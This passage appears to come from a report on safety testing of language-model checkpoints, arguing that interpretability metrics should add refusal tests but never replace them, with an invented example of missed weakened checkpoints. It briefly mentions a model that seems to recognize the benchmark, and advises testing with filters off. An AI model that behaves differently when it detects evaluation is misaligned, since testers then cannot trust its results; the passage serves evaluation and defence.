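Until someone carries out such a study, developers can use structural metrics to add tests but not to remove them. Every checkpoint that will reach users should go through the same minimum: a few hundred plain requests, attacks rebuilt for that checkpoint, more than one system prompt and a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. If the model will run behind filters, the tester should also test it with the filters off.

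Some internal signals justify testing beyond the minimum. The strongest is a metric crossing its threshold, if that metric has already predicted refusals for the same starting model and the same kind of training. A marked change in heads or MLPs that the original model needed to refuse is also worth following up, as is a shift in how the model processes harmful requests but not harmless ones. In each case, the change should be larger than the differences between runs with different seeds. A fall in head diversity averaged over the whole model doesn't meet any of these conditions by itself, but it might be a reason to check the training run for a fault if other checkpoints from the same process show no similar fall.

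Where possible, testers should choose the extra tests based on the structural change that prompted them. If the change appears only when the prompt contains a role play, they should try more role plays. If a neuron has begun to respond to an odd phrase, they should include that phrase in the prompts. If the model seems to recognize the benchmark, they should use requests that look more like ordinary use. If the checkpoint passes all these tests, the developer should rely on the behavioural results and record a false alarm, which will help to calibrate the metric later.

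An unchanged metric deserves much less weight. In the invented example, 4 of the 68 unflagged checkpoints were weakened, or 6%. If the alarm caught only half of the damage in a new model family, the figure would be 10 of 74, or 14%, not far below the company's starting rate of 20%. The company could discover this only by testing the unflagged checkpoints as well. In *Whatever the Odds*, Henry (2026) quotes Nanda's view that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment "but failure to do so tells us little". Attention metrics, for example, cannot detect damage confined to the last MLP. Running fifty harmful requests on a small open model takes a few minutes, so skipping them because a metric has not moved would save almost no time.
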